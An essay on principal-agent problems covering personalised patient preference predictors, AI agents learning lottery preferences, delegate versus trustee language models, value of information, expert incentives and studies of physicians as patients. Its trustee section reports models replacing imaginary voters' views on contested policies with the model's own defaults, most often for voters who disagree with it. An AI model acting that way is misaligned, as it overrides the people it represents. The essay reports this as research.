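Critics object that a prediction based on other people doesn't respect the patient as an individual. A devout woman might refuse a treatment for religious reasons, while the program might correctly predict her refusal from her age. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in 2024. They would take a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and train it further on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, medical records, blog posts, and answers the patient gave, while still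 well, to questions about treatment.

Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman whose brain is badly damaged after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. A survey might show that most young women would refuse. The personalised predictor might find signs in her own writing that she would want the feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

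### Is a personalised predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a predictor trained on a patient's writing fails no matter what she wrote. If her writing contains clear evidence about the decision, such as a message saying she would never want to live on a feeding tube, the family should read the message. Training a model on it loses the date, the recipient, and whether she was joking. If her writing contains no such evidence, the model will rely on patterns from its general training. The prediction is then based on other people, but it may sound like the patient, and the family can't tell the difference.

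Marchegiani would instead use software to search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and context. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

The strongest part of this argument is the danger of a confident answer without evidence. The claim that the predictor is unnecessary is weaker, because evidence about a person often consists of many small clues that mean little separately. Suppose the records contain nine remarks about illness and dependence. Seven are of kinds that are 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse the treatment as among people who would accept it, and the other two are of kinds that are 1.5 times as common among people who would accept it. If refusal and acceptance were equally likely at first and the clues are independent, the odds of refusal are now 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability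 of 88%. A grieving family might find it hard to combine all nine remarks.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.5 comes from other people, so the prediction still depends on general patterns. But a relative who reads the nine remarks also relies on a sense of what people usually mean by such things. The choice between a predictor and a search tool depends on whether the predictor or the relative weighs the clues better, which would have to be tested by experiment.

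In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) also say that only testing can settle the technical doubts. They had not finished or formally tested their own detailed prototype, but they point to a similar one, built with somewhat different methods by a team that included two critics of their proposal, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates for human surrogates. This is a promising start, but it is still below the 75% that a report needs to be useful in the operation example.

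Both sides also discuss a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model interviews with people and had it answer other questions as they would. Earp and colleagues give its accuracy as about 85%, but that figure is relative to people's own consistency. The model matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would be right 68% of the time. Marchegiani adds that the model was given the interview when it answered, and that a model trained on years of scattered messages would probably do worse. This is a reason to doubt the proposed training method but not prediction in general, since software could first find the relevant messages and then predict from them.

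Any such test faces the same difficulty as the surrogate studies. Researchers can't check a prediction against the wishes of someone who can no longer express them, and patients who recover may not want what they would have wanted before. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing relatives and software on hypothetical scenarios, and studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide.

Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, that patients decide what will happen to them by writing an instruction, while a prediction is only evidence of what they would probably decide. The definition of a perfect agent used so far depends only on the option chosen, so under it a correct prediction is as good as an instruction. But someone who wants to make the decision personally loses something when software makes it, even if the software chooses correctly. Funer and Hempeler accept predictors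 where patients have left no guidance, but would put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes beforehand as into predictors.

### Telling an agent or showing it

A principal who is awake and well can tell the agent what they want. Economists have often assumed that people know their own preferences, but people can know what they want without being able to describe it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares giving an AI agent written instructions with showing it the person's past choices.

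Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which offered different amounts of money with different probabilities. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI.

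Everyone earned $5, plus a bonus from one randomly selected lottery. That lottery could come from the subject's own new choices, or from those made by an AI that had seen only the instructions, an AI that had seen only the earlier choices, or whichever AI the subject had picked as their representative. Subjects therefore had a financial reason to write good instructions and pick the better AI. Ellis and Huang excluded 6 people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, and analysed the results for the remaining 267.

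Both AI agents used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The table shows how often choices based on each source of information matched the subject's new choices.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs of lotteries | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
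| Instructions written by the AI from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Past choices did better than written instructions by 3 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they were not between pairs of lotteries where nearly everyone prefers the same one.

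The difference almost disappeared when the AI wrote the instructions (73% versus 74%, not a significant difference). Written instructions can therefore convey the information that the choices contain, but the subjects struggled to write ones that did. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where the AI wrote about expected value. Subjects whose instructions were closer in meaning to the AI's also tended to have a smaller gap between the two agents, though this relationship was weak.

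Past choices helped most with people whose preferences were hard to summarise. Some questions tested for a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais, in which a person prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would make the same choice both times. Each subject could depart from expected utility in this or a related way up to four times. Each departure lowered the accuracy of the written instructions by about 4.1 points, but that of past choices by only 2.6. Among people with no departures, the two methods did not differ significantly.

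The results also varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of the subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Subjects were bad at telling which worked better for them. Of those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

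None of these methods produced a near-perfect agent. The AI was wrong 35% of the time when it knew nothing about a subject, and still wrong 26% of the time after seeing all 13 choices. A standard economic model did about as well, so analyzing the same choices more cleverly might not help much. Some of the remaining error may come from people choosing inconsistently, and no agent could eliminate that part.

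The result may also overstate how much an agent can learn from past choices. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and one easy and one hard question were old questions with the prizes multiplied by ten. A patient considering major surgery has usually never made a similar choice, so the agent would have to rely mostly on what the patient says. For such a patient, the difficulty of describing preferences supports the view that facts are easier to pass on than preferences.

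When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they got similar results. But the two models behaved differently when they had both kinds of information and the two kinds pointed to different lotteries, which happened in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A person's choice of agent can therefore affect the decision even when both agents have the same information about that person.

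### Delegates and trustees

A perfect agent would choose as the principal would if fully informed, which may differ from what the principal would choose today, because the principal may be mistaken about the facts. Political theorists have long debated a similar problem: whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the voters would, or a trustee, who votes for what he or she judges best for them. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

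Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for 100 imaginary American voters, whose biographies another model had written. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, either in the short and long term or in each of six five-year periods. In the version with six periods, the total for each vote was

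U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where *u₀* is the benefit in the first period and α is the weight on the future. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose "no" is worth 50 in every period, while "yes" is worth 40 in the first and 60 in each of the others. A trustee who ignores the future votes "no", and one who gives every period equal weight votes "yes", with the change at an α of about 0.51.

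On policies where experts broadly agree, trustees with a long view usually came closer to the experts' position than delegates did. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among trustees. But on policies where experts disagree, trustees moved towards the position the model took when it wasn't told about a voter. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o.

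The change was greatest for voters who disagreed with the model. For imaginary Republicans, agreement with the model's default on contested policies rose from 19% as delegates to 62% as trustees. For Democrats, it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The change was also larger for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes.

The experiment can't show that trustees got closer to the experts by reasoning better about the voters' interests. On every policy with an expert consensus, the model's default matched the experts' view, so a trustee who simply replaced each voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement. The results on contested policies suggest this happened at least some of the time. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they would have accepted the trustee's judgment. In addition, the models are now old.

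A perfect agent would combine the two roles by correcting the principal's factual mistakes and keeping the principal's values. A voter who opposes emission limits because they doubt that the climate is changing might want a trustee to vote for them, but a voter who accepts the science and cares more about their job in a coal mine might not. To represent both voters correctly, an agent must know why each opposes the limits, which their voting records wouldn't show.

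### When preferences don't settle the question

An agent should at least notice when its information about the principal is incomplete. Suppose a patient tells an agent that they care most about pain relief, then about a quick recovery, then about cost, and least about the number of appointments. One treatment offers good pain relief and few appointments, while another offers a quick recovery and a low cost. The patient's ranking doesn't settle which is better because it doesn't show how much more pain relief matters than the rest, so the agent needs to ask.

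Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four language models notice when the preferences they are given don't settle a question. They gave each model lists of ranked preferences and asked some questions that the lists answered and others that they didn't. To get an unanswerable question right, a model had to indicate that there was no way to tell. The models did much worse on these questions, and in several settings almost never got them right.

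All four models made the same kind of error. When asked to compare two sets of items like the two treatments, they almost always preferred the set with the highest-ranked item, even when that set had only one item and the other had 20. This would be correct for a patient who valued pain relief more than everything else combined, but the models had no evidence of that. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming it, and counting the answers in which they did as correct barely changed the results.

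Models differed more on another task, in which they had to work out from a list of comparisons whether someone preferred one item to another. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C, but for some pairs the list gave no such connection, so the preference couldn't be determined. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer or rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and an open model, OSS-120B, often stopped searching too soon and reported that a preference couldn't be determined when it could.

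Offering "not enough information" as an answer option helped with some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the list did determine the preference. An agent with this habit would ask the principal unnecessary questions instead of making unjustified decisions. Adding examples or telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably solve the problem either.

Letting the models write and run computer programs eliminated the errors from long lists. But the models were wrong every time on questions that the preferences didn't settle, such as some comparisons between two sets of items, because they wrote their assumption into the program. More computing power can help an agent work out what follows from a principal's preferences, but it can't supply preferences that the principal never expressed.

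## What it costs to close the information gap

An agent who doesn't know what a principal wants can ask, and a principal who doesn't know the facts can pay someone to find them. Both take time and money, so people who agree that a gap exists can still disagree about how much of it is worth closing.

Economists compare the cost with the value of information, the rise in expected utility from deciding after learning something instead of before. If *m* stands for what the decider learns, and *a* for the option chosen, then

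value of information = average over *m* of [ max over *a* of E(U(a) | m) ] − max over *a* of E(U(a)).

The first term is the average result of choosing the best option after each possible finding. The second is the result of choosing the best single option without any finding.

In the operation example, giving either the patient or a loyal surgeon the information they lacked raised the average from 1.5 to 1.75, so a consultation that provides this information is worth 0.25. If the consultation costs 0.3, the average falls to 1.45, so a hospital shouldn't require it for everyone.

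A consultation may still be worthwhile for some patients. Learning the odds changes nothing for a patient who will recover easily, but one who faces a hard recovery would otherwise decline the operation. Half the time, the consultation reveals good prospects, which make the operation worth 1 to this patient, so the consultation is worth 0.5. If only these patients have the consultation, the average across all patients rises from 1.5 to 1.6 after subtracting 0.3 for each consultation. Similarly, a surgeon who makes the decision needs to ask about recovery only when the prospects are poor.

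### Why it pays to stop early

Most investigations reduce uncertainty without removing it. Suppose an agent has to estimate the amount that would suit the principal best, such as a dose or an investment, and the loss is the squared error. At first, the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Each signal the agent buys equals the right amount plus independent, normally distributed noise, also with variance 1, and costs 0.04. After *n* signals, the average squared error is 1/(1 + n), so the total loss is

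1/(1 + n) + 0.04n.

| Signals bought | Remaining error | Bill | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.367 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |

Buying four signals minimizes the total loss. The fourth signal reduces the error by 0.05, which is more than its price, but the fifth reduces it by only 0.033, which is less. An agent who buys 24 signals has a very accurate estimate but the same total loss as an agent who buys none.

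A lower price makes more signals worth buying, but the error falls more slowly than the price. At a price of *p* per signal, the error left after buying the optimal number of signals is roughly √p, so halving it requires cutting the price to a quarter. At any positive price, it is worth leaving some error, because the benefit of one more signal eventually falls below the price. This depends on the signals being noisy. In the operation example, a single conversation reveals the missing number exactly, so the patient should buy that information if it costs less than it is worth.

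### Asking the principal

Answering questions about preferences takes the principal time and effort, and later answers tend to add less than early ones. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, two well-chosen past choices gave the AI most of the improvement in accuracy that all 13 did.

An agent can save effort by asking only what could change the decision. When the prospects are poor, the operation brings an expected relief of 5, so the surgeon only has to find out whether the patient would put the burden of recovery above 5. That is much easier to answer than exactly how large the burden would be, and an answer of 6 would lead to the same decision as an answer of 8.

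### Paying an expert to learn

Experts often have to investigate before they know anything useful about a case. Demski and Sappington (1987) named this setting in *Delegated Expertise*. The client can't see how carefully the expert investigated or what they found, so pay can depend only on the recommendation and on what happens afterwards. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, shows that the payments that make an expert investigate can also distort the decision.

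Suppose an investor consults an adviser about a project that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. Investigating costs the adviser 0.3 and reveals whether the chance of success is 100%, 60%, 40% or 0%, which are equally likely beforehand. The investor should go ahead only at 100%, since even at 60% the project's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Suppose also that the adviser has no money to lose, so the investor can only offer rewards. The investor can pay for a success, but nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out. The fee for advising against a project therefore has to be the same whether or not the advice was right.

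The lowest payments that make the adviser investigate are 2 for a success and 1 for advising against the project. An adviser who guesses expects 1 either way, while one who investigates expects 1.3, which just covers the 0.3 cost of investigating. But when the chance of success is 60%, this adviser expects 1.2 from recommending the project and 1 from advising against it, so the adviser recommends a project that the investor should reject.

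The investor could prevent this by paying 3 for a success and 1.8 for advising against, which makes the two recommendations equally attractive at 60%. That raises the adviser's average pay by 0.8, to 2.1. The bad recommendation costs the investor only 0.5 on average, because it comes up a quarter of the time and loses 2. The investor therefore does better to put up with it:

| Arrangement | Average result of the project | Average pay | Left for the investor |
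|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser, no project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser recommends the project at 60% and 100% | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Adviser recommends it only at 100% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Investor can observe the investigation | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The distortion favours going ahead, which is the only decision that reveals whether the adviser was right. Zermeño Vallés finds that the distortion generally goes in this direction if the adviser can choose from a menu of payment schemes after investigating. If there is only one scheme, the best contract may distort the decision either way.

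When the outcome becomes known whatever the client decides, letting the adviser choose from a menu of fees can remove the distortion. In an example from Zermeño Vallés, a gambler pays for advice on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. Suppose the adviser gives the Celtics a 40% chance of winning, and a winning bet of 1 on them earns a profit of 2. The expected profit from betting on the Celtics is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The adviser can recommend this bet while choosing a fee that depends on the Lakers winning. The adviser then profits from knowing who is likely to win and has no reason to recommend the wrong bet.

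The investor can also solve the problem by hiring an adviser who can afford to lose money. The investor could pay 1.2 for a success, charge 1.8 for a failure, and pay nothing for advice to stay out. The adviser would then expect 0.3 from investigating, and the investor would keep the full 2.2. *Buying Opinions* (2022) cites a similar result for experts who are indifferent to risk and must find the contract acceptable only when they sign it. *Principal and Expert Agent* (Malcomson, 2009) studies experts who dislike risk and identifies conditions under which the incentive to investigate doesn't conflict with the incentive to decide well.

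Sometimes the client can't base pay on the outcome. A leak may appear years after a home inspection, too late to affect the inspector's fee. *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard* (Chade and Kovrijnykh, 2016) assumes that the inspector can't misreport a finding but can be careless, and that pay depends only on the finding and on whether the client buys.

Suppose a careful inspector classifies 90% of houses correctly, while a careless one passes half of them at random. If 80% of houses are sound, a careful inspector passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so the buyer can encourage care by paying for a pass. If only 20% are sound, a careful inspector passes 26%, and the buyer should pay for a fail instead. If exactly half are sound, careful and careless inspectors both pass 50%, and no payment based on findings can reward care. Chade and Kovrijnykh prove that near this point the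 client does not hire the expert, however valuable the information would be.

Besides pay, authority over the decision can motivate an agent to learn. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that a principal may benefit from hiring an expert whose interests differ somewhat from the principal's, because such an expert can have more reason to investigate than a perfectly aligned one.

### Checking reports

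An agent who already knows the facts may misreport them, and checking is one of the monitoring costs that Jensen and Meckling described. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked which reports are worth checking. In his model, only a project's owner sees its earnings, unless the owner pays for an audit that reveals them to the investor. Without an audit, the owner has to pay the investor a fixed amount, because if the payment depended on the report, the owner would report whichever earnings led to the smallest payment.

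Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when earnings are low. Such a contract resembles a loan with a fixed repayment, where the lender examines the borrower's accounts only after a default. It also resembles insurance that doesn't cover small losses, so the insurer has only large claims to investigate.

Suppose a project earns 100 or 40 with equal probability, and the owner owes an investor 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. An audit costs 10. Auditing every report costs 10, while auditing only reports of a bad result costs 5 on average. The investor can cut the average cost to 2.5 by auditing half of those reports at random and taking everything from an owner who has lied. After a good result, an honest owner keeps 40. A dishonest one keeps 80 or nothing with equal probability, which is also 40 on average, so an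 owner who is indifferent to risk gains nothing by lying. Townsend showed that random audits can do better than fixed rules, and acknowledged that this weakened his results about fixed rules.

A patient can apply the same idea to a surgeon who profits from operating. This surgeon has no financial reason to falsely advise against an operation, so the patient needs a second opinion only on advice to operate. But a second surgeon may be mistaken or may also profit from operating, whereas Townsend's audits always reveal the truth.

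### Attention

Even information that is free and close at hand takes effort to absorb. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled this by assuming that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, treat as standard, people choose what to attend to so as to maximise

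expected utility − λ × information processed,

where λ is the cost of attention. The amount of information processed is the average reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, a standard measure from communication theory.

Consider again an agent who estimates an amount with an initial variance of 1, and suppose the agent gives the squared error a weight of *w*. The formula that Maćkowiak and colleagues derive implies that the best remaining error is

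λ/(2w), or 1 if that is smaller.

With λ = 0.4, an agent who puts a weight of 1 on the principal's loss leaves an error of 0.2. Halving that weight doubles the error to 0.4, and an agent with a weight of 0.2 or less gives no attention at all. Partial loyalty therefore makes an agent less informed as well as less willing to act on what they know. The error reaches zero only if attention is free.

These mistakes are more common when they do less harm. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who reads job applications this way and rarely turns down an outstanding candidate or hires a terrible one, but often misjudges borderline candidates. If the employer is confident enough beforehand that a candidate is good or bad, it is best not to read the application.

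### When more information does harm

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who decides alone. Suppose *a* is the option they would choose without the information. They can still choose *a* after any finding, so the best option given that finding is at least as good as *a*. Averaged over all possible findings, their expected utility is therefore at least as high as if they had decided without the information.

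The theorem assumes that the decider interprets the finding correctly and isn't distressed simply by knowing it. It also concerns averages, so a patient who accepts an operation on good odds may still do worse because of an undiscovered complication, as in the earlier example.

The guarantee no longer holds when someone else responds to what the decider knows. In *The Value of Private Patient Information in the Physician-Patient Relationship*, De Jaegher (2012) analyses a game in which a patient needs either a cheap treatment or an expensive one. The physician knows which one the patient needs and earns more from the expensive one. The patient has only an imperfect cue that the physician doesn't see, perhaps from reading about the symptoms. The physician recommends a treatment, and the patient buys it or refuses.

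Suppose, for example, that the patient is equally likely to need the cheap treatment or the expensive one. The right treatment is worth 1 to the patient, the wrong one −4, and no treatment 0. If the patient needs the cheap treatment, the physician earns 3 from providing it and 10 from providing the expensive one. If the patient needs the expensive treatment, the physician earns 3 from the cheap one and 12 from the expensive one.

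The physician can't always be honest in equilibrium. If patients believed every recommendation, the physician would always recommend the expensive treatment, but then patients would refuse it. So the physician sometimes recommends the expensive treatment unnecessarily, and patients sometimes refuse it. A patient with no useful cue is indifferent between accepting and refusing when the physician recommends the expensive treatment in a quarter of the cases where the cheap one would do.

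| How often the patient's cue is right | Unnecessary recommendations, when the cheap treatment would do | Patient's average | Physician's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 25% | 0.375 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 37.5% | 0.3125 | 4.2 |
| 75% | 8.3% | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| 100% | The patient ignores them | 1 | 7.5 |

Making the cue slightly informative lowers the patient's average from 0.375 to 0.3125. Patients whose cue suggests the expensive treatment are now more likely to believe a recommendation for it. The physician can exploit this by recommending it more often when it isn't needed, until these patients are again indifferent. Patients whose cue suggests the cheap treatment refuse the expensive one, but with a 60% cue there aren't enough of them to deter the physician.

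At 75%, there are enough of them that the physician has to be honest more often, so even some sceptical patients accept the expensive treatment and both sides are much better off. Complete information helps both even more, because the patient always gets the right treatment.

A patient can't avoid the loss by deciding to ignore a weak cue. If the physician expected the patient to ignore it and made unnecessary recommendations only 25% of the time, a patient whose cue suggested the expensive treatment would do better to accept every recommendation of it, and the physician would anticipate that too. De Jaegher points out that a physician may therefore give patients general information that leaves them worse off, because the physician gains from it.

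The harm depends on a strong incentive to overprescribe. If the physician earned 6 instead of 3 from the cheap treatment when it is the right one, the same 60% cue would raise the patient's average to 0.58. The model also assumes that patients can refuse treatment and that both sides reason in very sophisticated ways, which De Jaegher accepts may be unrealistic. The model doesn't show how often better-informed patients end up worse off in practice, but a health service can't assume that a little more information always protects them.

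Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Why it Pays to Conceal*, study a principal who can detect bad projects with both an information system and an expert. They find that the principal doesn't necessarily gain from having the system, and may prefer to ignore what it reveals.

### Can an uninformed principal judge what information is worth?

A principal who uses the formula has to know what they might learn and how likely each finding is. Critics can object that a principal who lacks the information often lacks this knowledge too. Suppose a patient who faces a hard recovery wrongly believes the chance of success is either 0.65 or 0.75. The operation is worthwhile for this patient only if the chance is above 0.8, so the consultation appears to be worth nothing. In fact the chance is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the consultation is worth 0.5.

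One reply is that the principal needs only a range of plausible answers. Even if success were certain, the operation would be worth only 10 − 8 = 2 to this patient, so no consultation about the odds can be worth more than 2. If no plausible answer would change the decision, the patient can skip the consultation. These limits settle some cases without any probabilities, but they don't show whether a consultation that costs 0.3 is worthwhile.

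Maćkowiak and colleagues think their theory fits best where people make the same kind of choice repeatedly, and so can work out or stumble on a good way to direct their attention. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of applications learns which lines matter. Maćkowiak and colleagues concede that the theory fits new and hurried decisions less well, such as what to look at when the car in front spins out of control. Wrong beliefs can do extra damage by leading people to look in the wrong places.

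Patients deciding whether to have major surgery are usually facing the decision for the first time, but the hospital has seen many others make it. The hospital can calculate how often a consultation changes what patients choose and how they fare afterwards, then recommend consultations to the patients likely to benefit. A patient can also start with a short conversation to find out whether a longer one is worthwhile, though even that takes some time or money before the patient knows how useful the information will be.

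The expert who charges for a consultation is often the person who best knows what it would reveal. A surgeon who earns a fee for each consultation has a reason to exaggerate its value, so the patient again has to judge advice from someone with a stake in the decision. Paying the surgeon for useful findings instead of time wouldn't fully solve this. According to *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), a principal can get an expert to acquire particular information only if the principal's own information makes it possible to reward the expert correctly for learning a little more. So a patient who can't tell a careful assessment from a careless one may be unable to buy the careful one, even if they know exactly what it is worth.

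## Whether well-informed principals get different decisions

Calculating the value of information does not by itself show whether people who have it make different decisions. Researchers can't give ordinary clients an expert's training and observe the effect, but they can study experts who become clients, such as physicians who fall ill, pharmacists who get headaches and estate agents who move house.

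These cases help separate losses caused by the principal's ignorance from those caused by conflicting interests or the expert's own errors. When one physician treats another, the patient knows the facts, but the treating physician can earn the same fees as from any other patient. When financial advisers invest their own savings, no interests conflict, so a poor choice must come from their own errors.

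### Choosing without an agent

Buying a headache remedy is a simple case because the shopper decides alone. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, cite research by Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues, who found that pharmacists chose a generic headache medicine about 91% of the time, compared with about 74% for the average shopper.

The average shopper therefore bought a branded drug 26% of the time, and pharmacists 9%. If the two groups differ only in what they know, ignorance explains 17 of the 26 percentage points, or about two thirds. That is a large share, but the missing fact, that generic and branded drugs are equivalent, is simple. A shopper who learns it can act on it at once, without persuading anybody.

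### Physicians who give birth

A woman in labour depends on an obstetrician, who may gain more from one decision than another. Under the usual American fee-for-service system, obstetricians earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and a caesarean takes less time on average. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) asked whether mothers who are physicians receive the same treatment as other mothers.

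Johnson and Rehavi matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's list of licensed physicians. Their main sample consists of 582,528 first births to women aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. In 3,286 of these births, the mother was a physician. They adjusted for age, income, the baby's weight and many medical risks, and repeated much of the analysis with records from Texas.

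Johnson and Rehavi found that physician mothers had fewer caesareans than other mothers. They put the difference at about 10% in their abstract and 7.5% in their conclusion, and attribute a quarter or a fifth of it to physicians choosing different hospitals and obstetricians. In California, outside hospitals owned by health insurers, the adjusted rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for physicians; the average rate was 29%. In Texas, physicians were still 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers with the same obstetrician.

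The whole difference in California came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun. Physician mothers were as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, when guidelines are clearer and there is time to ask questions. During labour, guidelines are often vague and few women can get an independent second opinion.

### The same patients under different incentives

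Physicians might have fewer caesareans simply because they like them less. To test this, Johnson and Rehavi studied a group of Californian hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case also provides the care. The HMO pays almost all its physicians a salary and gives extra money to medical groups that stay under budget. Caesareans cost the hospital more, so its incentives favour vaginal births.

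In the operation example, fully informed patients have the operation in three of the four cases. A surgeon who has to guess the recovery cost operates in two cases if loyal, and in all four with a private gain of 1.5. If information protects patients from an agent's incentives, those incentives should affect the treatment of uninformed patients but not of informed ones.

Mothers who were not physicians had caesarean rates almost 5 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, after adjustment for risk. Mothers who were physicians had about the same rate in both. Since the incentives had little effect on the mothers who knew most about childbirth, conflict of interest seems to do harm here mainly when the patient knows less.

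Johnson and Rehavi explain this with a model of the obstetrician's recommendation. Let *z* be how much a mother needs a caesarean, and z̄ the level above which a caesarean is better for her health. The obstetrician earns an extra profit π from a caesarean and believes that the mother is informed with probability *p*. An informed mother refuses a caesarean she doesn't need and is dissatisfied with an obstetrician who suggests one. An uninformed mother accepts the advice. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean whenever

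z ≥ z̄ − (1 − p)π / (2p).

Suppose π is 1. If the obstetrician thinks there is a 10% chance that the mother is informed, the threshold is 4.5 below the right level. At 50% it is 0.5 below, and at 100% it is right. If π is negative, as in the HMO's hospitals, the threshold is too high, and uninformed mothers have too few caesareans. The formula also implies that uninformed patients benefit from resembling informed ones, because an obstetrician who can't tell them apart has to be careful with both.

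Although the study is large, its evidence for the HMO's hospitals is limited because only 520 physicians gave birth there. About 161 of them had caesareans, compared with the 136 expected at the other mothers' rate, an unadjusted difference of 25 births. Johnson and Rehavi's statistical test is consistent with physicians' caesarean rate being anywhere from roughly 4 percentage points lower in these hospitals to 5 points higher. Physicians' response to incentives may therefore have been small, but it could also have been nearly as large as that of other mothers.

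### Knowledge or status?

Physicians differ from other mothers in more than knowledge. They often earn a lot and may lose income during a long leave, so they might avoid caesareans to recover faster. But women who were self-employed or owned businesses had about the same caesarean rate as other educated women. Physicians also had more induced labours and epidurals, which doesn't suggest a dislike of medical intervention.

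Differences between specialties are better evidence that knowledge matters. In Texas, physicians in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below those of other mothers, while the difference for physicians in other specialties was only about 1 point. If hospitals were only being kinder to colleagues, a dermatologist should benefit as much as a paediatrician. Johnson and Rehavi still can't entirely rule out that obstetricians give colleagues more attention as a professional courtesy.

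Physician mothers' health was also better. Outside the HMO's hospitals, serious tears were 1.2 percentage points less common among them, and so were infections. Tears occurred in about 9% of all births and infections in 4.5%. Physicians' babies were slightly less likely to be injured or to need a breathing tube, and hospital charges were 2.6% lower. If physicians had fewer operations only because obstetricians let them take greater risks, their health outcomes should have been worse.

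### Physicians as military patients

Frakes and colleagues asked the same question about many more kinds of care. They used ten years of American military insurance records, covering nearly 35,000 physicians, to compare physicians with other officers. They also compared the two groups' families, because physicians' families can ask them for advice and may resemble other officers' families more closely than physicians resemble other officers.

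They chose treatments on which medical guidelines are clear. "Low-value" care included blood tests and chest X-rays before minor operations such as cataract surgery, because guidelines advise against these tests for nearly everyone. They also counted caesareans as low-value, because the World Health Organization suggested in 2015 that only 10 to 15% of births should need one. "High-value" care included regular checks for diabetes, drugs for heart disease and childhood vaccines.

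The table gives some results for physicians themselves. The last column is the difference between the physicians' rate and the other officers' rate, divided by the gap between the other officers' rate and the recommended rate.

| Care | Other officers | Recommended | Difference for physicians | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesareans, all births | 31.0% | 15% at most | −1.7 points* | 11% |
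| Chest X-ray before a minor operation | 9.6% | 0% | −2.2 points | 22% |
| Any of four tests before a minor operation | 35.1% | 0% | −0.5 points* | 2% |
| All recommended diabetes checks in a year | 57.8% | 100% | +0.6 points* | 1% |
| Days covered by blood pressure drugs in the first year | 72.3% | 100% | +1.9 points | 7% |

*Not statistically different from zero.*

For low-value care, the differences were generally less than a fifth of the gap. Physicians' families did slightly better on some measures. For example, their children were a little more likely to have several of the recommended vaccines.

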